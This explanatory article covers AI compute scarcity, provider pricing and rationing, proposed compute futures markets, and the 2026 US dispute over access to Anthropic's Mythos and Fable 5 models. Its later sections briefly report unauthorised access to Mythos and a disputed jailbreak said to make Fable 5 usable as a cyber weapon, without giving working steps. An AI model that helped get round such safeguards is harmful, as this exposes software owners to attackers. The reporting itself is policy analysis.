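# Compute scarcity and who gets access to AI

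## What compute is and why access to AI can run short

Compute is the processing power of specialised computer chips. Companies need it to train artificial intelligence (AI) models and to run them, so every chatbot answer uses some. A provider's chips can produce only so many answers at a given speed, and when demand exceeds that limit, customers face slower service, usage limits or higher prices. People can also lack access for reasons that have little to do with chips, as in the April 2026 dispute over Claude Mythos, a model that the American company Anthropic at first offered only to selected organisations.

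*What is “compute”, and why does it matter?*, a guide from the AI Now Institute, a New York research group, gives three meanings of “compute”: the number of calculations a task needs, the hardware alone, and the hardware together with the software that runs it. Disputes over access are mostly about the hardware, specifically how many chips exist, how fast they are and who controls them.

### Chips, data centres and models

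An AI chip is a processor specialised for doing a vast number of simple multiplications and additions at the same time. *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes the two main kinds. Graphics processing units (GPUs), the speciality of the American firm Nvidia, were developed from chips for drawing images on a screen and are still fairly general-purpose. Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are more specialised. Analysts use Nvidia's H100, a GPU that went on sale in 2022 at about $34,000, as a unit of measurement. They convert a mixed stock of chips into "H100-equivalents", the number of H100s with the same total peak speed. The conversion is rough because two chips with the same peak speed can differ in how well they run a particular model.

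Large models need many chips working together, and an AI data centre is a group of buildings that holds them. The figures here come from *What you need to know about AI data centers*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI. A standard cabinet, a little over two metres tall, holds 72 GPUs and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a cabinet in an ordinary data centre. Air cannot carry off that much heat, so operators pump liquid through metal plates on the chips. OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, will need as much electricity as Seattle and cost about $32 billion to build and equip.

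Training is how a model learns from data. Training a frontier model, one at or near the highest capability of its time, can occupy tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months. Inference is running the finished model to produce output. A single answer takes little compute, but hundreds of millions of answers can take more than training did. The two activities compete for a company's chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between inference and research and development, which includes training. A company can therefore ease a shortage for its users by slowing its own research.

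Models read and write in tokens, short pieces of text that are often a word or part of one. Providers use tokens to measure work and set prices. Throughput is the number of output tokens a system produces per second across all its users.

Most people reach a model through an app, either free or for a flat monthly fee. Software developers more often pay by the token to use an application programming interface (API), which lets their own programs send requests to the model. The difference matters when chips are short. Lennart Heim, an AI policy researcher, explained in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* that a customer who uses AI ten times as heavily costs the provider roughly ten times as much. A heavy user of email costs hardly more than a light one. A provider that charges a flat fee therefore loses money on its heaviest AI users unless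 it caps their use, while API customers pay for each extra request. Some AI developers also publish a model's parameters, the numbers that training produced. Anyone who owns or rents enough chips can then run such an open-weight model without the developer's permission.

The supply of AI compute depends on a few companies at several stages. Nvidia designed about half of the roughly 20 million AI chips that the five largest designers had shipped by late 2025, and its chips made up over 66% of computing capacity in use, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Google came second. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all of the leading designs, with fast memory from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. It depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute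 at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Some firms that run the best-known models are not among these owners; OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute. OpenAI, with about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, and Google DeepMind, with about 1.6 million, probably had the most of any developer at the end of 2025, though the margins of error overlap. Anthropic had about 1.2 million. The five developers with the most compute probably account for under half of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The rest goes to smaller developers, open-weight models and older uses such as choosing what appears in a social media feed. Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

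### Three kinds of delay

Discussions of AI access often use "latency" for three different waits, which run from seconds to years and have different causes.

Response latency, the time a user waits for an answer, depends very little on distance from the data centre. In an example from Epoch AI, a signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to travel from Texas to New York, while a model that writes 100 words a second needs about ten seconds for a 1,000-word reply. A data centre on the Moon would add only about two seconds. A country therefore does not need its own data centres to get quick answers from a chatbot, although video games and self-driving cars may need faster responses. Heavier load on the chips does lengthen the wait. GPUs favour total output over quick individual results, according to course notes from the University of Illinois, and a provider can often serve more people at once by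 letting each wait a little longer.

Build-out lead time is the time between deciding to add capacity and having working chips. Some of its stages overlap. In *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?*, Lovely (2026) reports that the shell of a data centre takes 18 to 24 months in most American markets, but that the average wait for electricity is four years, a figure from the property firm JLL. Some companies avoid part of that wait by generating their own power from natural gas, as the Abilene site did at first. Elon Musk's company xAI reportedly built its first large data centre, Colossus 1, in 122 days after being told it would take two years. Once the building has a roof, Epoch AI allows about another 150 days for fitting out, installing the racks and connecting the network.

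Chip factories take longer to build, and nobody has found a comparable workaround. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said a factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full output, according to the trade site SemiWiki. Wei said on TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that a new generation of chip technology takes five to seven years to go from development to volume production. That figure includes research, so it is not the time needed to fill an order for an existing type of chip.

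Access delay is the time between a model's first use by a selected group and its wider release. It results from the developer's decision about when to release the model more widely. If the developer is holding the model back for fear of misuse, more chips will not speed up the release, although a lack of chips can be another reason to start with few customers.

### Rival goods, shortages and limits

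Economists sort goods by two properties. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for others, which is true of a sandwich but not of a radio broadcast. A good is excludable if its owner can keep people from using it. A cinema can turn away anyone without a ticket, but a town can hardly stop one resident from using its street lights. A good can have one property without the other. Fish in the open sea are rival, but it is hard to keep people from catching them. A cinema with empty seats is excludable, even though letting more people in would take nothing from the rest of the audience.

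*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) classes compute as both rival, because a chip can do only so much at once, and excludable, because whoever holds the chip can cut off everyone else. A trained model, by contrast, is a file that can be copied at almost no cost without affecting the original. Access to AI requires both, so a limited supply of chips can restrict access to a model that could in principle serve everyone. How directly one person's request displaces another's depends on how the chips' capacity is divided among requests.

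"Running short" can mean an economic shortage or a physical limit. An economic shortage exists when people want more of something at the current price than sellers offer. If a famous singer sells tickets for £10, thousands of fans will miss out. A higher price would end the shortage without adding seats, because the number of seats is fixed on the night.

AI has seen both shortages and rising prices. In late March 2026, some of the heaviest users of Anthropic's Claude found that they were exhausting a five-hour allowance in 20 minutes, and the company told subscribers that their allowances would run down faster at busy times. Heim interpreted this as AI companies choosing to limit usage, so that everybody could have some, rather than raise prices. On that reading, the subscribers faced an economic shortage, at least in part. A higher price would have ended it by driving away the customers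 least able or willing to pay. Prices have risen where companies rent chips from one another. Epoch AI noted in May 2026 that the hourly cost of a GPU had gone up by about 30% that year.

TSMC's factories are closer to a physical limit. They ran at 96.6% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, according to S&P Global (2026), which leaves little room for extra output at any price. That figure covers all of TSMC's products, including chips for phones and cars, and the company has been converting some older production lines to more advanced chips, so it has somewhat more room to increase AI chip output than 96.6% suggests. Physical limits on computing supply also change over time, and how long each one lasts depends on how long it takes to build new capacity. TSMC raised its 2026 investment budget to between $60 billion and $64 billion, and the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter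 has doubled about every nine months since 2024.

Complaints about scarce compute predate the current shortage. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, told the US Congress that his company was so short of GPUs that it would be better off with fewer users, and the AI Now Institute described Microsoft as rationing access to its hardware.

### The idea of governing compute

Governments began to use chips in AI policy before anyone had explained the reasoning at length. The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and a year later a presidential order required companies to report large computing clusters to the government. The researcher Tim Hwang had drawn attention to the role of compute in 2018, but the fullest explanation came in February 2024 from Sastry and colleagues, a group of nineteen from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes. They argued, for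 four reasons, that compute is easier to govern than data, algorithms or skilled people, which AI development also needs.

Large compute clusters can be detected because each holds tens of thousands of chips, uses as much power as a town, and has cooling equipment that shows up in satellite photographs. A determined builder could still put one underground, and finding a data centre does not reveal what its owner is running.

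Compute is excludable, meaning that people can be kept from using it. Ideas are much harder to withhold. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. Compute is also quantifiable. Inspectors can count chips and look up their speeds, but nobody has a good measure of a research team's talent.

The last reason is that the supply chain is concentrated. One company makes most of the advanced chips and another makes the machines needed to produce them, so a government with influence over either company can affect the whole world's supply. New suppliers cannot easily enter because the technology takes so long to master. For example, ASML's most advanced machines took decades to develop.

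Sastry and colleagues thought these properties could help governments see who is building advanced AI, steer compute towards beneficial uses and enforce rules. They disagreed among themselves about which of these powers anyone should use. They warned that such controls could invade privacy and concentrate power, and recommended leaving small-scale computing alone.

The argument for controlling AI through compute is stronger for training than for inference. Training a frontier model takes a large cluster that is hard to hide. Running one copy of it might take only a few dozen chips, and someone who has stolen or downloaded the model can do that almost anywhere. Serving millions of people still takes a very large amount of hardware, so controlling compute does more to limit how widely a model is used than to keep a small group from using it.

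How easily compute can be controlled is also a separate matter from how scarce it is. The paper reported that even companies with multibillion-dollar budgets were waiting months or years for large orders, but its four reasons why compute is easy to control would still apply if chips were plentiful. It is therefore a separate question whether chips, the capacity to run models, and trust in those who use and host them are limited in a way that matters, as oil or electricity can be. The other question is whether access to AI is a product to buy and sell, a security matter, something the public is entitled to, or a subject for states to settle with one another.

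## The case for leaving access to the market

On the commercial view, access to AI is a service that companies sell. Customers decide what it is worth to them, and the price determines who gets how much. Supporters can accept that governments should act against fraud and monopoly, but they do not want officials deciding which uses of AI deserve chips.

### What prices do

Suppose a data centre has one free hour of computing and two firms want it. One needs to translate a safety recall that must go out today. The other wants to sort an archive, which could wait until the weekend. Neither the provider nor a government official is likely to know which job is more urgent, but each firm knows whether its own job can wait. If the price goes up, the second firm has a reason to wait. Friedrich Hayek made the same argument about raw materials in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). When tin becomes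 scarce, manufacturers use less of it because it costs more, and they don't need to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for tin.

High prices also give people a reason to produce more. The economist Julian Simon thought this would keep raw materials from ever running out in a way that mattered economically, and in 1980 he challenged the biologist Paul Ehrlich to a bet. *Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) cites the bet as a precedent for AI. Ehrlich and his colleagues picked five metals, and Simon bet that they would become cheaper. Over the next decade the world's population grew by more than 800 million, yet all five metals fell in price after inflation, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. The result depended on the dates. According to the investor Jeremy Grantham, Simon would have lost on four of the five metals if the bet had run until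 2011. High prices may eventually bring new supply, but that does not help a customer who needs chips this year if the next factory is years away.

Efficiency has improved faster than chipmakers can build factories. Litowitz and colleagues report that the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell from $60 to $0.06 per million tokens between November 2021 and late 2024. They credit better chips and software, smaller models that match older large ones, and price competition from freely available models.

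Lower prices let customers try uses that nobody had planned. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that cost about a tenth as much to run as comparable ones. Litowitz and colleagues write that customers responded by using more AI in jobs that had been too expensive before, such as real-time translation and bulk document processing. A planner would have had to foresee each of these uses and set chips aside for it, while a customer needs only an idea and enough money to test it.

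### How providers charge and ration

AI companies rely on prices less than this theory suggests. API customers do pay per token, usually more for output than for input, so they have a reason to keep answers short or choose a cheaper model. They can often also get a discount for waiting or pay extra for speed.

In early 2026, for example, Anthropic charged $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens for standard use of its Claude Opus 4.6 model. A batch service, for work that could wait up to 24 hours, cost half as much. A "fast mode" produced output up to 2.5 times as quickly for six times the standard price. The table applies these rates to a job in which the model reads 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, and writes 20,000. It uses an assumed standard speed of 50 output tokens a second and excludes the time the model takes to read the input.

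| Service | Cost of the job | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| Batch | $0.50 | Usually under an hour, with a limit of 24 hours |
| Standard | $1.00 | About 6 minutes 40 seconds |
| Fast | $6.00 | About 2 minutes 40 seconds at best |

The fast service saves four minutes for an extra $5, or $75 for each hour saved. A programmer who earns more than that and can do nothing else while waiting might buy it. A company that runs the job overnight would choose the batch service. Heim told Scientific American that use of AI models peaks when people are awake, so a provider can run delayed jobs on chips that would otherwise be less busy. OpenAI has sold a similar half-price batch service since 2024. In 2025 it added a priority service, which costs more per token and offers faster, steadier responses at busy times.

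Subscription allowances can work like prices too. In March 2026, Anthropic made them run down faster at busy times, which in effect raised the price of working then. Suppose a hypothetical $20 plan covers 100 requests, and each busy-hour request counts double. Someone who works only in busy hours gets 50 requests at 40 cents each, instead of 100 at 20 cents. That person has the same reason to move work to a quieter time as an API customer who faces a higher price.

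Other limits are harder to notice. Scientific American reported that Anthropic stopped some outside tools, including OpenClaw, from drawing on its flat-rate subscriptions. Several weeks earlier, the head of its coding product had said that a default setting for how the model thinks was now lower. Heim noted that ChatGPT's automatic mode chooses which model answers a question, and that Anthropic had begun to give users a smaller model, Claude Sonnet, by default. Ojha, in *The Compute Crunch*, adds slower responses, withheld features and generous treatment of strategically important customers. Ojha argues that companies ration this way because they are competing for users and cannot simply raise prices until demand falls.

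These methods weaken the argument from prices. Customers can compare prices but can hardly compare default settings they do not know about. Reaching a limit also does not show whether a subscriber's next request is worth more or less than somebody else's. But subscribers with urgent work can often switch to paying by the token, so the price still helps allocate capacity among people who know about that option and can afford it.

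Large buyers reserve capacity years in advance. In remarks that Ojha reproduces, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the risk. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $10 billion a year at the start of 2026, after growing tenfold each year. If that growth continued, the company could use $1 trillion of compute a year from the end of 2027, a commitment of $5 trillion over five years. But it would have to order the compute a year or two ahead, before knowing its revenue. If revenue reached only $800 billion, Amodei said, "no hedge on earth" could save Anthropic from bankruptcy. He preferred to buy less and risk having more demand than the company could serve.

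The limits that annoyed Anthropic's customers in March therefore came partly from a defensible business decision. OpenAI, which had bought more compute, called the decision a "strategic misstep" in a leaked memo and promoted its own capacity as a reason to choose OpenAI. Ojha suspected the leak was marketing. A supporter of the market could still welcome the rivalry, since it rewards the company that forecast demand better and gives customers an alternative.

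A provider can also drop a product to free capacity for its other products. In 2026 OpenAI began to shut down Sora, its video-generation platform, while the number of developers using its coding assistant, Codex, rose to four million a week. Ojha attributes the closure partly to a need for compute. The decision partly fits the commercial view, because OpenAI learned from its customers which product was growing and changed its plans. But Sora's users had no chance to outbid the programmers, because OpenAI's managers made the choice using their own estimate of each product's future value to the company.

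### Trading compute like oil

Some people want to go further and create a public market in compute. In a Bloomberg essay, *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute*, Salmon (2025) points to oil and radio spectrum as precedents. Oil companies struggled to raise money for exploration until crude oil futures arrived around 1983 and brought more investors into the market. In the 1990s, governments began to auction radio frequencies instead of choosing who received them. The Economist also compared compute to oil in an October 2026 article headlined "AI compute is the new oil–and needs a new market".

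Paul Milgrom, a Stanford economist who shared the 2020 Nobel prize for work on auctions, helped design the spectrum sales. His firm, Auctionomics, announced plans in 2025 for a compute auction with the trading company OneChronos. Buyers of compute, like buyers of spectrum, often need a package. A company that wants 1,000 linked chips for a month may have little use for 500, so it needs a way to bid for all 1,000 or none.

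A traded market needs a standard product, such as one hour's use of a particular chip, and a price index, which is a published average of what people pay for it. Traders can then use the index to settle futures, which are contracts that fix a price now for a later date. Most compute futures would probably settle in cash at first, so nobody would have to deliver any computing.

Suppose a start-up will need 1,000 GPUs for 30 days next spring, or 720,000 GPU-hours, and buys futures on a GPU rental price index at $3 an hour. If the index rises to $3.60, the start-up pays $432,000 more in rent but gains $432,000 on the futures. If the index falls to $2.40, the start-up saves $432,000 on rent and loses the same amount on the futures. Either way it pays $2.16 million in total, if its own rent matches the index. If its provider charges $3.90 when the index is at $3.60, the start-up pays another $216,000.

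Data-centre owners and their lenders have the opposite problem, because they lose money when rents fall. EconoTimes' *Hyperliquid Policy Center Urges CFTC to Permit AI Compute Futures* (2026) describes a proposal that would let them trade their risks with AI companies. An owner who has fixed a future rent can borrow against it more easily, so futures might lead to more building. Futures might also have helped with Amodei's problem, because a company with too much reserved compute could sell futures that would pay out if weak demand for AI pushed rents down. But the market would have to be enormous to cover a commitment of $5 trillion, so futures could probably remove only a small part of that risk.

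American exchanges have prepared contracts of this kind but have had to wait for the regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). In August 2026, CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) gave October 5 as the first trading day for futures on the rental prices of two Nvidia chips, the H100 and the newer B200. Silicon Data would supply the price indices. Two other exchange operators, Intercontinental Exchange and Architect, were developing rival contracts based on different indices, according to Chmiel's *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5* (2026).

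The CFTC's chairman, Michael Selig, supports a market in compute derivatives. Kitco's *US CFTC seeks comment on compute derivatives as AI demand grows* (2026) reported him saying that America could not win the AI race without a robust one. But CME could not get approval in time for its October date, according to Campbell, in *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*. The CFTC extended its review to November 9, citing "novel or complex issues". Nodal and Architect were also seeking approval in mid-November, according to Srinivasan (2026), in *Compute Desk raises $45m to build clearing infrastructure for compute futures*. Bautzer's *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures* (2026) reported that CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, complained in August that his contract faced a long review while the prediction-market company Kalshi already offered a similar product.

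The CFTC's *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) gives reasons for caution. Traders treat one barrel of a given grade of crude oil much like another, but the price of an hour on a B200 can vary dramatically by provider, region and type of contract. A derivative could be based on the price of tokens instead, but a token from a weak model is not worth the same as one from a strong model.

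A second difficulty is that most spending happens under private agreements, at prices outsiders cannot see. Some indices therefore rely on the rates providers advertise. A large provider that also traded futures could raise its advertised rate, sell little at that rate, and profit when the index went up. The CFTC asked what safeguards would prevent this, and whether it should allow contracts based on data it cannot check.

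Electricity has futures markets even though it is hard to store in commercial quantities. The fact that an unused hour of computing is lost for good is therefore a smaller obstacle to compute futures than it may seem. The Hyperliquid Policy Center, an advocacy group for a cryptocurrency-based trading platform, cited electricity contracts as a model in its response to the CFTC. The CFTC had received more than 100 responses by late October, according to *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* (Srinivasan, 2026).

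### Objections and replies

Prices work as Hayek described only if sellers compete, but a few companies dominate the supply of compute. The CFTC warned that dominant companies might be able to manipulate prices and give some customers better terms than others. *The New Standard Oil* (Blakeley, 2026) compares today's technology companies to Standard Oil, which once controlled most American oil refining, and describes them as expanding until they control everything from raw materials to power generation. A company that owns both the chips and a leading model can favour its own model when capacity is short, and a rival that rents from it may have to wait.

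Defenders of the market can answer that AI companies do compete. OpenAI tried to win over Anthropic's customers when Anthropic ran short of compute, and DeepSeek undercut its rivals on price. Owning several stages of production can also add capacity, as when a data-centre company builds its own power plant. These arguments are strong for AI models but weaker for chips and data centres, because a customer who switches AI developers may still depend on the same few suppliers. Competition law could deal with that without putting the government in charge of who gets access.

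Exclusive deals raise a similar concern. Microsoft was OpenAI's only cloud provider until January 2025, so other cloud companies could not compete for one of the world's largest buyers of compute. One defence of such deals is that a supplier will invest more in a customer that cannot leave. Microsoft's money paid for capacity that OpenAI could not have afforded alone, and the exclusivity ended without a ban as OpenAI's needs grew. A smaller developer would have less bargaining power to get out of such a deal.

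Long contracts can also shut out newcomers. If a few companies have reserved most of next year's chips, a start-up with a better use for them may find nothing to rent at a reasonable price. Ojha reports that CoreWeave, a company that rents out GPUs, raised its prices by 20% and asked for multi-year commitments. Suppliers have a strong reason to want such commitments. Heim told Scientific American that TSMC would go bankrupt if it built a factory without a customer and used less than 80% of its capacity. Without long commitments, there might be fewer chips for anyone to rent. If their contracts allow, companies can rent spare reserved capacity to others, and a public market would make that easier. They might refuse to rent to a competitor, though, and a company unsure of its future needs might prefer to leave some chips idle.

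Favouring certain customers is common in business, and larger buyers usually get lower prices. It does more harm during a shortage, when serving a favoured customer may mean turning another away. A start-up cannot easily tell whether it is paying more than its rivals if everyone negotiates in private. A reliable price index would help, but one that left out private deals would miss the discounts the start-up wanted to know about.

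Even a competitive market would neglect some valuable work. A university laboratory might want to use AI to look for new uses of an old, unpatented drug. Patients might benefit, but the laboratory could not charge them for the discovery, so it can bid for computing power only with its research budget. An advertising company that expects a modest profit could outbid it. Economists call such benefits to other people positive externalities, and they expect markets to produce too little of the work that creates them.

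Supporters of the market usually reply that a government can give the laboratory money to bid for compute, without running its own computing service. The laboratory would still face a price that reflects what the chips could earn elsewhere, so it would have a reason not to waste them. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 instead recommended a better financial market for compute as a way to give start-ups and academics large-scale access, as the CFTC noted. Such a market would help a laboratory protect an existing budget against rising prices, but it would do little for one that could not afford the current price, because futures make costs more predictable without making them much lower.

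Prices can also leave out costs to other people. Litowitz and colleagues argue that American industrial electricity, at about seven or eight cents per kilowatt-hour, is priced below the full cost of generating it, including the harm it causes. Under a high projection of demand, AI companies would pay about $23 billion for electricity in 2028, while other customers and the environment would bear part of the true cost. If so, AI is too cheap in this respect, and buyers use more of it than they would at the full price. A tax or a higher electricity tariff could correct that and still let customers decide how to use AI.

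Willingness to pay also depends on how much money a buyer has. A wealthy company may pay for a slightly quicker answer while a poor clinic goes without a useful one, and the price alone cannot show which would benefit more. Grants could help the clinic, but an official would then have to decide which clinics and laboratories deserved the money, and would have some of the same trouble judging the value of each use that Hayek thought made planning difficult.

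## The case for governing access as a security matter

A sale of AI can satisfy both the seller and the buyer and still harm someone else. For example, a customer could use a model to break into a hospital's computers and steal patient records. Supporters of the security view argue that some models are dangerous enough, or useful enough to soldiers and spies, that a government should have a say in who uses them. They also argue that government agencies need assured capacity on the best models, even when other customers would pay more for it.

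### Danger and capacity

A tool that finds flaws in software helps whoever uses it first, whether that is a bank fixing its systems or a thief breaking into them. In tests, Claude Mythos found thousands of previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and web browser, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. The model succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking exercises and was the first to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network.

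Attackers and defenders both want AI models that can find software flaws, so it matters who gets them first. If the firms that maintain important software get access a few weeks early, they can repair many flaws before criminals learn of them. Selling access to the highest bidder would not ensure that defenders get it first, because a criminal gang may be able to outbid a rural hospital. Anthropic accepted this reasoning when it withheld Mythos from the public and offered it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing.

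That leaves the question of who should decide who gets access. A government has intelligence about foreign hackers that it may be unable to share with a company, and it has to deal with the consequences if a power grid or a payment system fails. An AI company knows its own model better, but it earns money from each customer it admits and would bear only part of the damage from a disaster.

A separate argument is that the government needs reliable access for its own security work. The US Departments of Energy and the Treasury help protect the electric grid and the financial system. They could use Mythos to find companies and local governments that are vulnerable to attack, as Axios reported in *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*. Agencies are also building AI into systems that act without human oversight, which is why the American Security Project's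 *Securing the Stack* (2026) calls continuity of compute a national security priority. An agency that relies on a model to monitor its networks cannot wait for a busy provider to free up capacity.

In April 2026 the White House reportedly opposed a plan on two grounds, danger and limited capacity. A model's danger is a reason to keep some people from using it however many chips there are, while limited capacity is a reason to serve the government before other customers only as long as there aren't enough chips for everyone.

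### The dispute over Mythos

About 50 organisations had access to Mythos in April. They included operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies such as the National Security Agency, which gathers electronic intelligence. Anthropic proposed adding about 70 companies, and the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House opposed the plan.

According to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, the Journal reported that David Sacks, an AI adviser to the White House, and other officials believed Anthropic had less compute than its competitors and feared that more users would limit the government's own access. Bloomberg cited an unnamed official, and The Next Web gave misuse as a second reason for the objection to wider access. On the day Anthropic announced its limited release, a small group of unauthorised people in a private online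 forum got into Mythos.

Anthropic first declined to comment. A spokesperson then told Axios on the record, in *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, that "Compute is not a constraint" and that the company was discussing additional users with the government. This contradicts the argument about capacity, but it does not deny that the White House objected or address the fear of misuse. The objection and both reasons for it come from press reports that relied at least partly on unnamed officials. None of these accounts gives the number of chips that ran Mythos or the share of their output that agencies used, so outsiders cannot check who was right.

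The officials' belief was plausible. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic had less compute than OpenAI at the end of 2025, and in March Anthropic had tightened its subscribers' limits. It had signed new deals with Amazon, Google and Broadcom, but the extra capacity would take time to arrive. But a company that is short of compute overall can still have enough for one product. Anthropic could have moved chips to Mythos from its research or its cheaper models. Seventy companies is a small number compared with its ordinary subscribers, although each company might run the model for days on millions of lines of code. "Compute is not a constraint" may therefore have meant that Anthropic was willing to put these customers ahead of others.

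The government's motives are harder to judge because the administration that thought Anthropic had too many customers was also treating it as both a threat and a supplier. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by designating the company a "supply chain risk", a label normally reserved for foreign adversaries. Meanwhile, the White House was drafting guidance that would let agencies work around the designation and adopt Mythos, according to Axios' *Scoop: White House workshops plan to bring back Anthropic*.

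### From a voluntary order to a forced withdrawal

President Trump began his term promising to free AI from government constraints, and his advisers disagreed about how far Mythos should change that. He was due to sign an order on model reviews on May 21, but the White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reported that Sacks had called the president that morning. He reportedly warned that a "voluntary" review could become a licensing system in practice. The draft had given the government 90 days to review a model. The order Trump signed on June 2 allowed 30 days, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

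Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), agencies develop a classified test of how well models can hack, and the director of the NSA uses it to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners. The public gets access later still, so its total wait can exceed 30 days. The order states that nothing in its section on this process authorises a mandatory licence. It also tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. The order deals with the danger of hacking and has no provision for reserving compute for the government.

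Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department took the much more forceful step of sending Anthropic a letter telling it to stop all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic's new model for the general public. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening. Bloomberg, in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), reported that a US official confirmed the department had sent the letter.

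Anthropic and Sacks gave conflicting accounts of the cause. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company believed that the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards. It said the technique it had reviewed was essentially to ask Fable to read some code and fix the flaws. According to Anthropic, the flaws this exposed were minor and already known, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find them too.

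Sacks, who had by then left his White House post, said a grave vulnerability made the model usable as a cyber weapon. He said that a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated the jailbreak, and that Anthropic had then refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) compares the two accounts and concludes that the facts remain unclear. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, an unnamed senior official told Politico that the government turned to export controls only after officials had spent hours pleading with Anthropic to cooperate.

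The restrictions ended in stages. More than 100 American institutions regained Mythos while the public was still waiting for Fable, according to *The Once and Future Fable*, a post on the forum LessWrong. If all of them had been using it before June 12, the White House's objection in April had not kept the programme small for long. Anthropic announced on June 30 that the department had lifted the controls, in a notice reproduced by Willison (2026), and began restoring access the next day. In his letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The law firm Spencer Fane noted in *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* that the letter set no criteria for doing so.

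OpenAI had meanwhile agreed to limit its own new model. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), which relied on one unnamed source, reported that two White House offices had asked the company to restrict GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. OpenAI confirmed on June 26 in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it was starting with a small group at the government's request, and said it did not think such a process should become the long-term default. The group had about 20 members, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

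General release followed on July 9, 13 days after the preview began. Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) cited a source who said the government had given a "green light" after tests by the Commerce Department's AI centre. A White House official replied, "No such permission is required or granted", and said companies decide when and how widely to release their models.

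### Is it a licensing system?

A licensing law requires a company to get permission before it sells something. A licensing system can also exist in practice, if a company is legally free to refuse a request but expects to suffer for refusing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), written on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, argued that the June order had created this second kind of system despite the order's wording.

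Adam Conner made a longer case in August, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argued that officials now set the standard for a model, choose its first users and decide when the public can use it. No single step amounts to a licence, but the treatment of Anthropic showed every other developer what might happen if it refused.

The two cases from June partly support Conner. If Sacks's account is right, Anthropic refused a request and then received an order. OpenAI received a request two weeks later and complied. But OpenAI called its decision voluntary, and it acted before the government had finished its review procedure. A clearer test would be a case in which a company turned down a request under the finished procedure and released its model without punishment, but no such case has become public.

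The White House says it completed the procedure on August 1, but it had not published the text by October 13. In a Lawfare article that day, *The Many Open Questions* (2026), Conner asked which models the procedure covers, who has been allowed to read it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Protect Democracy, a legal advocacy group, had sued four federal bodies on September 1 to obtain the text, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis (Allen, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). Without the text, outsiders cannot tell whether the finished system is as voluntary as the White House says.

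### What existing law allows

Under export law, the Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. The department had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. According to Rozenshtein, it first enforced export controls on access to an AI model in June 2026.

It is doubtful whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. Sending a foreigner a copy of the model's parameters clearly transfers the technology, but a foreigner who types a question into Fable receives only an answer. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The letter also cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but the letter itself applied to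 foreign nationals from all countries.

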